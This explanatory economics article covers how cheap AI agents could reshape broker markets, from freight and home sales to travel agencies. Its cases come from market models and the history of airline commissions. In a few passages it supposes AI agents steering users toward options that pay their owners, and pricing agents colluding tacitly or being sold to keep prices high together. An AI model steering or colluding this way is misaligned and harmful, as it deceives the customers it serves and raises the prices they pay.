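# AI Agents as Brokers: What Happens to Intermediary Markets When the Work Costs Almost Nothing

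## What brokers are paid for and what AI agents change

An intermediary is a person or firm, such as a travel agent, stockbroker, estate agent or online marketplace, that earns money by bringing two sides of a deal together or by standing between them. A broker is an intermediary that arranges a deal between others for a fee or a margin, usually without owning what they trade. Brokers spend much of their time finding people, comparing offers, haggling and filling in forms, and software can now do much of that work. An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that searches, negotiates and transacts on someone's behalf with little supervision. Running it for one more deal costs very little, so a firm that relies on it can undercut a firm that employs people. Economists and investors disagree about whether brokers will vanish, use the software themselves and keep the savings, or lose the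 work to a few technology companies that charge for it in some other way.

### The jobs inside one deal

Suppose a manufacturer needs to ship a load of plastic pots but has no truck. American trucking consists largely of small firms. Carriers with fewer than 100 trucks hauled 72% of the truckloads arranged in 2025 by C.H. Robinson, one of the country's largest freight brokers, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The manufacturer could call such firms itself, but it often calls a broker instead. Nearly 28,000 brokers arrange transport for roughly a third of all freight shipped in the United States, according to Husch Blackwell's *Supreme Court Clears Path for Negligent Hiring Claims Against Transportation Brokers* (2026).

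That one phone call buys several different services, and a home seller who hires an estate agent buys much the same bundle.

| Job | Arranging a truckload | Selling a home | What the job takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Find a carrier with a free truck on the right day | Find buyers | Information work |
| Comparison | Weigh price, timing and equipment | Weigh offers against recent sales nearby | Information work |
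| Negotiation | Haggle with the shipper and the carrier | Haggle over price and repairs | Information work |
| Paperwork | Contracts, delivery records, invoices | Contract and disclosures | Information work, sometimes a licence |
| Vouching for quality | Check the carrier's safety record and stand by the choice | Check that the buyer can pay | Information work and a reputation |
| Holding money | Collect from the shipper, pay the carrier | Keep the deposit safe until the sale closes | Capital, often a licence or bond |
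| Bearing blame | Answer in court for a careless choice | Answer for a misleading description | Assets or insurance, and someone to sue |

An AI agent can do the first four jobs cheaply, because they consist of reading, writing and talking. Vouching is partly information work, such as looking up a carrier's safety record, but the broker's assurance is worth something only if the broker loses money or customers when it proves false.

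Barnes & Thornburg's *No Longer a Free Ride* (2026) recounts how the broker C.H. Robinson hired a carrier named Caribe Transport II to haul a load of plastic pots. At the time, federal regulators had given the carrier only a "conditional" safety rating and had documented problems with its drivers' qualifications, their hours and its crash rate. The truck veered off course and struck Shawn Montgomery, who had stopped on the shoulder. He lost a leg and sued both the broker and the carrier. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026) reports that on May 14, 2026 the US Supreme Court held that federal law does not block such a claim against a broker. The justices did not decide whether C.H. Robinson had been careless, only that a state court may hear the question. Crowell & Moring's *Bad Match, Big Consequences* (2026) advised brokers to document how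 they vet carriers and to set a reasonable policy for choosing them. Software could keep that record more thoroughly than a hurried employee does, but it could not pay the damages if a broker were found liable.

A US freight broker needs both a licence and capital. To register, it must persuade the federal motor carrier regulator that it is fit, willing and able to do the work, according to J. J. Keller's *How do I become a broker?*. It must also have a surety bond or trust fund of $75,000 in effect. Under the rule in eCFR's *Property broker surety bond or trust fund*, that money goes to shippers or carriers if the broker fails to carry out its contracts. These requirements are the same whether people or software handle the calls.

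### What the customer pays, and where the money goes

A freight broker earns the difference between what the shipper pays it and what it pays the carrier, as Faegre Drinker explains. The broker therefore gains when the shipper pays more or the carrier accepts less, so its interests partly conflict with those of both. An intermediary's take rate is the share of a transaction's value that it keeps. C.H. Robinson's take rate in its North American surface business was 14.6% in the last quarter of 2025, so on a $1,000 haul the carrier would have received about $854 and the broker $146.

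A broker pays two kinds of cost out of its share. Marginal cost is the cost of handling one more transaction, such as the hour an employee spends on the phone about the pots. Fixed cost, such as building the computer system or obtaining the licence, does not depend on the number of transactions. The $75,000 of security comes to $150 a load for a small broker that arranges 500 loads a year, and a fifth of a cent a load for a company with 37 million shipments.

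C.H. Robinson's accounts give a rough idea of the sums at stake. In 2025 the company had about $2.73 billion left after paying for transport and for the produce it trades, or about $74 for each of its 37 million shipments. Around $52 of that went on running the company, and the remaining $22 was operating profit. The average is crude because it includes the produce business and because shipments range from part of a truckload to a sea container. AI agents directly affect the $52. Whether the $22 shrinks too, and whether customers see any of the savings, depends on how hard rival brokers compete.

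### Coase's transaction costs and the case for AI agents

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist if markets can coordinate work through prices. He answered that using a market costs something, because someone has to learn the prices, negotiate the terms, write the contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Economists call these transaction costs, and when they are high, a firm will do a job in-house rather than buy it. Brokers can earn a living wherever they can do this work for less than it would cost their customers.

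*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest application of this idea to AI. The paper is by five researchers at MIT, Harvard and Boston University, one of whom also works for Amazon. The "singularity" is a steep fall in transaction costs. Many of those costs are labour costs, according to workshop slides for the paper (Horton, Shahidi and colleagues, 2025), and AI lowers the cost of labour. The slides also include a counterexample, Kurt Vonnegut's essay about how he enjoyed going out to buy envelopes, but few people enjoy filling in insurance forms.

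An agent's principal is whoever it acts for. Shahidi and colleagues use the word both for a consumer who sends out a shopping agent and for a company that puts an agent on its own website to deal with consumers, so an agent that deals with a consumer may be working for the company. In their account, a principal hires a human agent because the agent's time is cheaper, because the agent is better at the task, or because the principal wants to stay hidden, as Disney did when it bought land for Walt Disney World anonymously. They expect people to use AI agents for the same reasons. In an interview with LaMontagne, in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, Shahidi added experience as a reason, since a professional has done the deal many more times than the customer ever will. He also said that the industry hardly matters compared with "the shape of the transaction."

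The paper describes that shape through five features of a market:

- The stakes are high, as in buying a home or choosing an investment.
- There are more possible counterparties than a person could look at, as in rentals or freelance hiring.
- Judging each option takes a lot of effort, as in business procurement.
- One side knows more than the other, as with used cars and insurance.
- One side has far more practice. A family buys a home perhaps once a decade, and the professional across the table deals in them daily.

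In all five, a person samples and guesses, while a program can read everything. The argument is most convincing for the second and third features, where the obstacle is the amount of work. It is weaker for used cars, because a hidden fault may not appear in any document an agent could read. Customers with a lot to lose have the most reason to want a thorough search, but also the most reason to want someone they can sue.

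Shahidi and colleagues add another limit, which is that an agent has to know what its principal wants, and some preferences are much easier to state than others. A home seller cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about schools, commuting time, layout, safety, resale value and much else, including several things the buyer could not put into words. They therefore expect AI agents to spread sooner where preferences are simple. By that reasoning, agents should spread on the seller's side of a home sale before the buyer's.

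Cheap agents would also bring about deals that nobody now bothers to make, because they can keep going long after a person would give up. An agent can ask thirty plumbers for quotes, watch a price for months, or start negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in the summer of 2027. AI may therefore affect brokerage partly by adding transactions that take no sales from human brokers.

### Why copyable software should be cheap

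Human agents often charge a percentage of the deal, and the sums can be large where one side's gain is the other side's loss. Shahidi and colleagues attribute this to scarcity and incentives. Excellent negotiators are scarce, and each can handle only one negotiation at a time. In a dispute over a million dollars, a slightly better negotiator may be worth tens of thousands, so clients bid up the fees of the best. A percentage fee also motivates agents to work extraordinarily hard.

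Neither reason applies easily to AI agents. A program that negotiates well can handle any number of negotiations at once, including both sides of the same one, and it doesn't need a commission as an incentive. The authors conclude that AI agents should have less pricing power than human ones. But they add that if an agent performs better with more computing power, each party to a large deal has a reason to buy more than its opponent, so the price could still rise with the stakes. They expect a limit to this, since the gains from extra computing should diminish at some point.

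This argument has a gap, because cheap copying lowers the cost of supply, but the price depends on who has the right to make the copies. Word processors also cost nothing to copy, yet their makers have charged well for them for decades. Shahidi and colleagues recognise the problem in discussing the companies that train the underlying AI models at high fixed cost. They write that if a successful agent provider has to own such a model, the market for agents is likely to become as concentrated as the market for models. Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, and economists often measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. If the 28,000 American freight brokers were all the same size, which they are not, their index would be below 1.

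### The strong prediction and the answer to it

Disintermediation is the removal of an intermediary so that the two sides deal directly. The word dates from the 1960s, when American savers took money out of banks, whose interest rates the government had capped, and bought securities themselves. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which the investment research firm Citrini Research published on February 22, 2026, applies the idea, though not the word, to an imagined economic crisis. It is written as a memo dated June 2028 and described as "a scenario, not a prediction". In the story, US unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak.

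In its fictional scenario, Citrini Research argues that American companies spent fifty years building a layer of profit on human limits. People run out of time and patience, and they accept a bad price to avoid more clicks. The firm writes that what people called relationships in these trades was often "friction with a friendly face." An AI agent does not get bored, so in the scenario that profit disappears. Travel booking sites fall first, by the end of 2026. Insurers lose the 15–20% of premiums they had earned from customers who renew without looking around. The commission on the buyer's side of a home sale drops from 2.5–3% to under 1% in big cities. Food delivery companies suffer because AI coding tools let dozens of newcomers build rival apps in weeks, and customers' agents check all of them for every order.

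These figures are inventions or unsourced estimates, not evidence. Investors still took the piece seriously. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) attributed part of that week's market dip to it, and Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's radio play about a Martian invasion. Fortune (2026) reported that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal of the economic forecast. The claim about brokers does not depend on that forecast, because commissions could collapse without mass unemployment, and vice versa. The claim is strongest where an intermediary profits from its customers' inertia, as with the insurance renewals. It is much weaker on deposits, bonds and lawsuits, which the memo's account of home sales and delivery apps leaves out.

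The opposing view is that a new intermediary usually replaces the old one, which economists call reintermediation. In the 1990s many people expected the internet to let manufacturers sell straight to the public. Some did, but shipping small orders and answering customers' complaints proved expensive, and a manufacturer's website had to compete with many others for attention. Amazon and eBay became the new intermediaries. Easy searching also didn't bring prices into line, although many economists had predicted it would. Shahidi and colleagues note that sellers of the same goods kept charging different prices, partly because firms learned to make their prices harder to compare. They expect firms to try the same against AI agents.

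On this view, the agent is the next middleman. Citrini Research imagine every major AI assistant offering to shop for its users, but say little about how the assistants' owners make money from it. Shahidi and colleagues think the service may well be free to the user, funded by advertising or the sale of other products. That would give the owner a motive for steering, which means directing customers to the option that pays the intermediary best rather than the one that suits them best. Much would then depend on whether people bring their own agent to a marketplace or use one the marketplace supplies. Shahidi told LaMontagne that the technology allows either, and that the choices companies and regulators are now making will be hard to reverse.

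Existing brokers can buy the same software. C.H. Robinson now uses AI at every stage from the first quote to the final payment, and reports a productivity gain of more than 40% since the end of 2022. Across the whole company, its share of what customers paid rose from 15.6% in 2024 to 16.8% in 2025 because revenue fell faster than gross profit. One year in a weak freight market is limited evidence of who will get the savings once competitors catch up.

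## What economic theory predicts for prices and the number of firms

C.H. Robinson spent about $52 a shipment on running the company in 2025, and AI agents could remove a good part of that. Economists usually start from one of two nineteenth-century models to work out who would get the savings. In both, identical firms sell an identical service, but they compete on price in Joseph Bertrand's model and on quantity in Antoine Augustin Cournot's.

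### Bertrand: undercutting until someone leaves

Suppose two brokers each spend $120 in staff time on a deal, plus $50,000 a year on an office, a licence and a computer system. Customers go to whichever broker charges less. If one charges $140, the other can charge $139 and take all the business. The undercutting stops at $120, because any lower fee would lose money on every deal. At that fee neither broker can cover the $50,000, so one of them has to close.

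*The Biotechnology Sector* (Sheldon, 2008) gives the general result that, under this kind of price competition, a market can sustain only one firm if entry has any cost that a firm cannot recover. That firm can then charge a monopoly price, which in this example might be well above what several less aggressive brokers would have charged.

In a well-known objection, which Sheldon also recounts, William Baumol and his collaborators argued in the early 1980s that if entry and exit cost nothing, even a lone firm has to keep its price near cost, because otherwise a newcomer could enter, undercut it and leave with a profit. Critics replied that the established firm can cut its price as soon as a newcomer arrives, and that newcomers who expect this will stay away. Both arguments apply to AI brokers. A firm that rents its software by the month risks little by trying a new market, but its established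 rival can change its prices within seconds.

### Cournot: how many firms fit

In Cournot's model, each firm decides how many deals to handle, and the fee settles at the level where customers want the total number on offer. The model fits brokers that hire and train staff for the year ahead, because staffing limits how many customers they can serve. Each firm restricts its deals somewhat because extra deals lower the fee on all its others, so the fee stays above marginal cost.

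Let P be the fee and Q the total number of deals a year, with demand P = a − bQ. The number a is the fee at which the last customer gives up, and b is the amount by which the fee must fall to attract one more deal. Each of n brokers has marginal cost c and fixed cost F. A broker that already handles q deals gains P − c from one more but loses b on each of the q, so it expands until P − c = bq. Combining this with the demand equation gives

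q = (a − c) / (b(n + 1)) and P = (a + nc) / (n + 1).

Before paying its fixed cost, each broker earns bq², or (a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²). New firms enter as long as that covers F. The number of firms is therefore the whole-number part of

(a − c) / √(bF) − 1.

The table compares three kinds of brokerage firm in a market where nobody would pay more than $200 for a broker's help (a = 200) and the fee has to fall by $2 to attract each additional thousand deals (b = 0.002). Firms in the first column employ people. Those in the second use AI, and each has to build its own system for $3 million a year. Those in the third rent an equally good AI system cheaply.

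| | Human brokers | AI that each firm builds | AI that each firm rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost of a deal | $120 | $2 | $2 |
| Fixed cost of each firm | $50,000 | $3 million | $50,000 |
| Number of firms | 7 | 1 | 18 |
| Fee | $130 | $101 | about $12.40 |
| Deals a year | 35,000 | 49,500 | about 93,800 |
| Profit of all brokers together | 0 | $1.9 million | about $77,000 |
| Customers' gain | $1.2 million | $2.5 million | $8.8 million |

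The customers' gain is the most that each of them would have paid, minus the fee, added up over all the deals.

Each of the seven human brokers makes $10 on each of 5,000 deals, which exactly covers its fixed cost. When a firm builds its own AI, the marginal cost of a deal falls by $118 to $2, but the fee falls by only $29. A second firm would push the fee down further, but both would then lose about $820,000 a year, so the second firm stays out and the first keeps most of the saving. When firms can rent the software instead, the marginal cost is still $2, but the market supports 18 firms and the fee falls by nearly the full $118.

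In this model, the fixed cost determines who keeps the saving, and the fee falls in large steps as a lower fixed cost lets more firms enter. If the system cost $2.1 million, a second firm could enter and the fee would drop from $101 to $68. At $1.2 million, there would be three firms and a fee of $51.50. Human brokers could also limit what a lone AI broker charges if they were cheap enough. At $120 a deal, they are no threat to a firm charging $101. If people could do the work for $80, human brokers would charge $90, and the AI firm could not charge $101.

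The result for rented AI may be too optimistic. Firms in Cournot's model cannot serve more customers than they planned for. Rented software can take on almost any number overnight, which is closer to Bertrand's assumption. Eighteen identical brokers who undercut each other to $2 could not pay their $50,000 each. Some real brokers would survive because they are not identical, and Sheldon notes that firms selling different varieties compete less fiercely on price.

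The model also assumes that customers know every fee and trust every broker equally. It rules out collusion, though pricing software may learn to collude without being instructed to, and it leaves out the possibility that easily produced bids will overwhelm the people who have to read them. It also takes the fixed cost as given, although firms might choose to spend more than they have to.

### When firms choose their own fixed costs

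Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (2007, first published in 1991) dropped that last assumption. Some entry costs, such as the price of a factory, depend on the technology, while others, chiefly advertising and research, depend on how much firms spend to compete. Economists call the second kind endogenous sunk costs. "Endogenous" means that competition determines their size, and "sunk" means that a firm cannot recover them if it leaves the market.

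If technology sets the entry cost, a bigger market supports more firms. In the version of Cournot's model that Sheldon uses, a market four times as large supports twice as many. But Ford and Stern (2011) explain in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* that when firms can spend money to make their product more attractive, this is true only up to a critical market size. Beyond that size, firms try to outspend each other on quality or advertising, because an improvement earns more when more people might buy the product. Rivals have to match the spending or leave, so the number of firms stops growing and may fall as the market expands.

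Sutton examined twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Robinson and Chiang later tested his theory across a range of industries in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (1996) and found support for most of it. In industries without this kind of spending, the minimum level of concentration was lower and fell faster as markets grew. Paul Ellickson studied supermarkets in 51 local markets and found that four to six firms took most of the sales, whatever the size of the market. These firms had kept investing in distribution systems so that every store could stock a greater variety of products.

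The same could happen to the 18 AI brokers in the example. Each rents the same software, but one could advertise heavily or pay to adapt the software to its private records of past deals. That might be worth the money in a national market, though not in a small regional one, and the other brokers would then have to spend more too. Spending is most likely to escalate where customers would pay extra for a better agent or a familiar name, as they might when selling a home.

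Customers are not necessarily worse off with fewer firms. Ford and Stern measured customer welfare as quality divided by price, and in a simulation it kept rising past the critical size even though the number of firms fell and the price rose. However, this result comes from one run with one set of numbers, and the measure counts whatever firms spend on attracting customers as an improvement in the product. That assumption is more plausible when firms spend the money on a better negotiating agent than when they spend it on making their brand better known.

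### Prices that are hard to compare

Customers in both models see every price. *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (Ellison and Ellison, 2009) examines what happens when searching gets easy but sellers resist it. Ellison and Ellison collected a year of hourly prices for memory modules from Pricewatch, a website that listed computer parts from cheapest to most expensive. They matched these prices to the sales and costs of one retailer that got most of its business through the site.

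Shoppers were extremely sensitive to price. For the retailer's cheapest modules the elasticity was −20 or more, so a 1% price rise cut sales by roughly 20%. The textbook rule for a firm selling a single product sets the profit margin at one divided by the elasticity, or 3% to 6% here, but the retailer's average markup was about 12%.

The sellers had found ways to make prices harder to compare, which Ellison and Ellison call obfuscation. Some listed a module for $1, then added $40 for shipping and handling at checkout. Pricewatch made them offer standard shipping for no more than $11, and at least one company then warned that orders sent that way might take two weeks to arrive. Others sold goods with no warranty and a 20% fee on returns. The most common trick was to list a poor module at about cost and persuade visitors to buy a better one. The retailer's markup on its best modules was around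 25%.

According to Ellison and Ellison, competition did not eliminate these profits because sellers had little reason to list their poor modules further below cost. A lower price would attract more visitors, but mostly bargain hunters who buy the poor module and nothing else. An honest seller could not easily opt out, because a decent module at a fair price would appear on the list behind dozens of cheaper offers.

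An AI agent would get around much of this, because it can read the returns policy of every shop on the list. But sellers can use AI too. Ellison and Ellison's *Supplement to "Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet"* (2009) describes a simple contest in which the search engine spends money to make comparison easier while retailers spend money to make it harder. Better technology lowers the cost of both, so in theory comparison could end up easier or harder. A seller could, for example, use AI to write different terms for every customer, so that no two quotes would be for quite the same thing. Shahidi and colleagues note that companies have already begun to tailor their online content to AI models.

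### Whoever runs the comparison

A perfect comparison service would have trouble getting paid. If it drove every seller's price down to marginal cost, sellers would have no profit to pay it with, and shoppers would have no reason to use it, since every seller would charge the same. Ellison and Ellison call this the search engine revenue paradox.

*Information Gatekeepers on the Internet and the Competitiveness of Homogeneous Product Markets* (Baye and Morgan, 2001) showed how such a service can still make money. *Search & Competition II* (Noyes and Saunders, 2004), a set of slides for an MIT class, explains the model without most of the mathematics. In the model, each town has one shop, and going to the next town costs too much, so every shop charges its local customers the monopoly price. A website, the gatekeeper, then offers to list prices, and can charge shops for a listing and shoppers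 for access.

In Baye and Morgan's model, the gatekeeper of a price-listing site earns most by charging shoppers little, so that all of them subscribe, and charging shops so much that only some shops advertise. If every shop advertised, prices would fall to cost and the gatekeeper would lose its income. Shops in effect choose at random whether to advertise and at what price. Shoppers buy from the cheapest shop listed, or, if none has advertised, from their local shop at the monopoly price. Advertised prices are lower than unadvertised ones, but they vary between shops and stay above cost. Baye and Morgan could not say in general whether the gatekeeper benefits society. The listing fees are higher than would be best for society, and Noyes and Saunders point out that a gatekeeper may profit from opening a site that does more harm than good.

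A gatekeeper that takes a cut of every sale can do even better. In Ellison and Ellison's supplement, sellers can reach customers only through one search engine, which charges them for each sale. The search engine makes comparison as easy as possible, because it can keep more when sellers compete harder. It then sets its charge so that customers pay the monopoly price. With the numbers from the table, AI brokers with a marginal cost of $2 would pay the search engine $99 a deal and charge their customers $101, the same price a single firm would charge if it owned all the software. The brokers would have nothing left to cover their fixed costs, so they would need some help to survive.

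An AI assistant that chose brokers for its users could end up in this position. Its power would depend on how easily customers could go around it. Noyes and Saunders criticise Baye and Morgan for assuming that shoppers have no other way to buy online. A seller has some protection if it can offer a lower price on its own website, which is why intermediaries have used parity clauses to forbid lower prices there. Competition from other gatekeepers would also limit the assistant's power. Ellison and Ellison expect competing search engines to charge sellers less, but sellers still advertised different prices when Lin (2007), in *Competing Gatekeepers*, added more comparison sites to Baye and Morgan's model.

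### Brokers who know what they are looking at

Some fees pay for expertise. A person buying a used car often can't tell a good one from a bad one, so they offer only an average price. Owners of good cars then tend to keep them, which lowers the quality of the cars on sale and leads buyers to offer even less, a cycle economists call adverse selection. A dealer can break this cycle. Learning to judge cars isn't worthwhile for someone who buys one every few years, but a dealer can use the skill in hundreds of sales and also has a reputation to protect. Biglaiser (1993), in *Middlemen as Experts*, proved that such a middleman can leave society better off in every equilibrium of a fairly general bargaining model. In a market like this, a fee above the cost of handling the deal is partly a return on the dealer's skill, and removing the dealer could leave good cars unsold.

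Judging quality would presumably cost less if AI agents became the experts, but *Middlemen* (Biglaiser and Li, 2018) gives a reason to doubt that this would be purely a gain. In its model, a car's quality depends on how well the owner has looked after it, which nobody else can observe. A middleman inspects the car and makes a single offer, and an owner who refuses can still try to sell directly to the public.

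If the middleman inspects cars perfectly, buyers will assume that any car sold directly by its owner is one the middleman rejected, and they will pay little for it. The owner of a good car then has no good alternative to selling to the middleman, who can offer next to nothing. Owners foresee this and stop looking after their cars. Biglaiser and Li find that owners' effort also collapses when there are very many middlemen. If inspection is imperfect, a middleman may strengthen or weaken the owner's incentive to take care of the car.

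The result depends on the middleman making a take-it-or-leave-it offer to an owner who has already paid for the maintenance. An owner who could bargain, or who could show buyers the same inspection report, would be in a stronger position. Cheap AI inspection could well make such reports common. Even so, the model gives a reason not to assume that better information always improves a market, especially when only the intermediary has it.

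### Dependence on the companies that supply the AI

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes ways AI agents could increase or reduce market power. Agents that can search with little effort should intensify competition among sellers. The paper also cites a theoretical model in which an AI adviser can lower a monopolist's price by slanting its recommendations.

Economies of scale, on the other hand, could favor large brokers. In the table, every AI broker has a marginal cost of $2 however many deals it handles. Hadfield and Koh suggest that costs may instead fall as a firm does more business, because its agents' work produces data that improves the agents, and the firm can copy each improvement to all of them. The largest broker would then have the lowest costs. Companies that use data to make predictions run into diminishing returns, but Hadfield and Koh conjecture that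 agents will differ in this respect. They add that large firms do not necessarily have market power, and that market power does not necessarily harm consumers.

Most brokers will not train their own AI models. Shahidi and colleagues name Decagon, Harvey and Sierra as companies that already build agents on other companies' models. If firms like these succeed, the market for agents need not be as concentrated as the market for models. But concentration among model suppliers could still raise prices for customers, even with hundreds of successful brokers, because the supplier's price is part of each broker's marginal cost.

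In the worked example, suppose a single company supplies the model that all the AI brokers rent and charges them for each deal. Its most profitable charge is $98. Each broker's marginal cost is then $100, nine brokers enter, and customers pay a fee of $110. The brokers only just cover their fixed costs, while the supplier collects $4.41 million a year. Nine equal firms have an HHI of about 1,100, compared with about 1,400 for the seven human brokers, so by that measure the market has become more competitive. Yet customers pay $9 more than they would pay a monopolist that had built its own system, because the brokers add their own margin to the supplier's.

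Competition among suppliers would change this. If two of them offered equally good models and undercut each other as Bertrand described, the charge would fall towards cost and the fee towards $12.40. An inferior alternative would also limit the charge. Hadfield and Koh note that some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Suppose brokers could use one of these for free, but its extra mistakes raised the cost of handling each deal from $2 to $32. No broker would then pay more than $30 a deal for the better model. At that charge, there would be 15 brokers and a fee of $42.50. The fee customers pay in this case depends on how much better the best model is than the free one, and how easily a broker can switch.

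A supplier might also raise fees without openly charging brokers for it. An agent's value depends partly on which agents other firms use, and some may work better with agents of the same kind. Hadfield and Koh point out that a supplier could therefore "backdoor" collusion by selling rival firms agents that are good at keeping prices high together. Brokers would have a reason to buy such agents, and could truthfully deny ever discussing their prices with a competitor.

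## Travel agents: from airline commissions to online booking sites

American travel agents have used other companies' software since the 1970s, so their trade is an early example of brokers who depend on a few suppliers. It also shows what happens to brokers when the businesses that pay their commissions stop paying.

### Reservation systems and their owners

In the late 1960s airlines began using computer reservation systems to automate how their staff sold seats and tracked flights. From the mid-1970s they offered the systems to travel agencies too, which saved both sides many phone calls. American Airlines developed Sabre with IBM, and other large airlines followed with their own.

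*Airline Ticketing* (2003), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the owners used these systems against other airlines. An owner's flights got the best places on the travel agent's screen, even when a competitor's flight was more direct and cheaper. Another airline could get a better place by promoting the system to travel agencies in cities where it had many flights. The rest paid higher booking fees for a worse position. The display order steered travelers even though the travel agent had not chosen to steer them.

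Federal rules adopted in 1984 ended biased screens but did less about booking fees. An agency office typically used only one system, often under an exclusive contract lasting several years, so an airline had to be on every system to reach every agency. The agencies chose the system but the airlines paid for the bookings, so the agencies had little reason to care about the price. Between 1996 and 2001 the typical fee rose from $3.27 to $4.28 per flight, or 31%, while prices in general rose 9%. A return trip with one connection each way has four flights, so booking it in 2001 cost the airline about $17.

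The airlines sold their stakes in the reservation systems between the mid-1990s and June 2003. Three systems, Sabre, Galileo and Worldspan, handled 92% of US bookings, and they competed for travel agencies by paying them. The average system paid agencies $22.3 million in 1995 and $233.4 million in 2002. This competition enriched the agencies, mainly the largest ones, but did not lower the fees the systems charged airlines. The Justice Department concluded in 2003 that the systems had market power over the airlines, while GAO did not have enough information about the systems' costs to reach a conclusion.

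### How the airlines cut commissions to zero

Airlines also paid the agencies directly. The standard commission was 10% of the ticket price in the early 1990s, and the airlines began to cut it in February 1995. The table applies each cut to two domestic return tickets, using the dates and rates in *The Travel Agency System Today* (2002), a chapter of a report to Congress by the National Commission to Ensure Consumer Information and Choice in the Airline Industry.

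| From | Standard commission | On a $300 ticket | On an $800 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 1995 | 10% | $30 | $80 |
| February 1995 | 10%, at most $50 | $30 | $50 |
| September 1997 | 8%, at most $50 | $24 | $50 |
| October 1999 | 5%, at most $50 | $15 | $40 |
| August 2001 | 5%, at most $20 | $15 | $20 |
| March 2002 | None | $0 | $0 |

Travel agents did not respond to the caps by sending their customers to airlines that still paid the full 10%. Delta announced the first cap and lost no agency business. TWA went back to the old commission after settling an antitrust case, but its sales did not increase, and it brought the cap back several months later. The airlines learned that they could cut commissions without losing sales. An agent who steered a customer away from Delta probably risked losing that customer, especially one who was collecting Delta's frequent-flyer miles.

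The internet explains only part of the fall in commissions. Airlines started taking bookings online in 1996, a year after the first cap, and in 1999 travellers still bought only 7% of tickets online. By then the cuts had saved airlines as much as $4.3 billion, according to an earlier GAO report. The internet mattered more when airlines stopped paying standard commissions altogether. By 2002 travellers were buying 30% of tickets online, and traditional agencies' share had fallen from 67% to 46% in three years, so airlines had another way to reach customers. Electronic tickets, introduced in 1995, also helped because airlines no longer had to post paper tickets to customers who booked from home.

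Selling through software was also much cheaper for the airlines. GAO collected figures from several of them on the average cost of a booking.

| Where the traveller booked | Cost to the airline, 1999 | Cost to the airline, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional travel agency | $45.93 | $30.66 |
| Online travel agency | $25.12 | $19.43 |
| Airline's own website | $23.40 | $11.75 |

Part of the difference came from travel agents' habit of booking, cancelling and rebooking a trip while the customer decided, because the reservation systems charged for the changes. Online customers generally had to pay at once.

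Between 1999 and 2002, the average major airline cut its yearly distribution costs by $189 million, to $544 million. Its payments to travel agencies fell by $211 million, which accounted for the whole saving and offset a slight rise in its other distribution costs. It is harder to tell how much of the saving reached passengers. Those who booked online got special web fares, sometimes hundreds of dollars below what an agent could offer. Average domestic fares also fell by 11.6% in the first eight months of 2002, but this was during the slump after the September 11 attacks, when airlines would have had to cut prices anyway. Large US airlines had operating losses of almost $10 billion that year, so they did not keep the saving as profit for long.

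### The agents who left and the agents who stayed

The number of US travel agencies peaked at 23,937 in 1994 and had fallen to 16,470 by the middle of 2002. The decline was gradual at first because people were flying more. The National Commission found that agencies' air ticket sales grew until 2000, when they reached $83.5 billion. Their commissions had peaked at $6.64 billion in 1997 and were down to $4.8 billion in 2000, a little under 6% of sales. Sales and commissions both dropped sharply after the recession and the September 11 attacks in 2001. Some of the agencies that closed in 2001 and 2002 might have survived the commission cuts in a better economy.

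Employment also fell only after a delay. The industry employed 191,600 people in 1997 and 185,200 in 2000, according to FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Five years after the first commission cap, there were still more travel agents than when the cap began. By 2005, industry employment had fallen to 125,100.

Counts of travel agents alone, without the industry's other workers, cover more recent years. The *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* put the number at 124,030, not counting the self-employed. Travel Weekly's *Labor Department forecasts 12 percent drop in travel agent jobs by 2024* gives an official figure of about 74,100 for 2014. By 2025 there were 61,500. The number of agents has therefore fallen by at least half since 2000, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects little further change, with 100 more agents by 2035. The median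 wage rose from $12.09 an hour in 2000 to $24.11 in 2025, slightly faster than prices.

Agents who stayed in business had to replace the income from airline commissions. Before 1995, fewer than 2.8% of agents charged customers a fee for booking flights. About 40% of agencies did so by 1999, and a projection for 2002 put the figure at 95%. A consultant to the National Commission found that leisure customers didn't much mind fees of up to $25 but would probably resist $40. Many of them had never knowingly paid an agent before. A ticket had cost the same with or without an agent because the price included the airline's commission, but a separate fee made it cheaper to buy directly from the airline.

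Small agencies turned to trips that are hard to arrange online, such as cruises and hiking or cycling holidays. Large agencies had business travellers, whose employers often required them to use a particular agency. That agency knew the company's negotiated fares, kept its records and could change a complicated itinerary at short notice. Less than 10% of corporate travel was booked online in the early 2000s. The largest agencies also had enough volume to negotiate private bonuses, which airlines kept paying after the standard commission ended. Their volume also earned them most of the money that reservation systems paid to agencies.

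The market became more concentrated as a result. GAO found that agencies selling more than $50 million of air travel a year had almost doubled their total sales since 1995, while sales at agencies below $2 million had fallen by 32%. The largest agencies made up less than 1% of all agencies but almost 60% of sales. Human agents also lost much of the simple work to software.

### Who sold the tickets instead

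Much of the flight business moved to direct sales by airlines, with no intermediary. Around 2002, airlines' own websites sold 57% of the tickets bought online, and online agencies such as Expedia and Travelocity sold 43%. The newer low-cost airlines relied most on direct sales. JetBlue painted its web address on its planes and got 63% of its revenue through its website, compared with 10% from traditional agents.

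Airlines wanted to cut costs, but the National Commission concluded that they also wanted to deal with passengers directly so that passengers would do less comparison shopping. A travel agent could tell a customer that another airline was cheaper, and for the airlines Expedia was not much better. Expedia, started by Microsoft, and Travelocity, owned by the reservation company Sabre, both had the money to become powerful intermediaries. The five largest US airlines responded by setting up their own online agency, Orbitz, which took its first bookings in June 2001.

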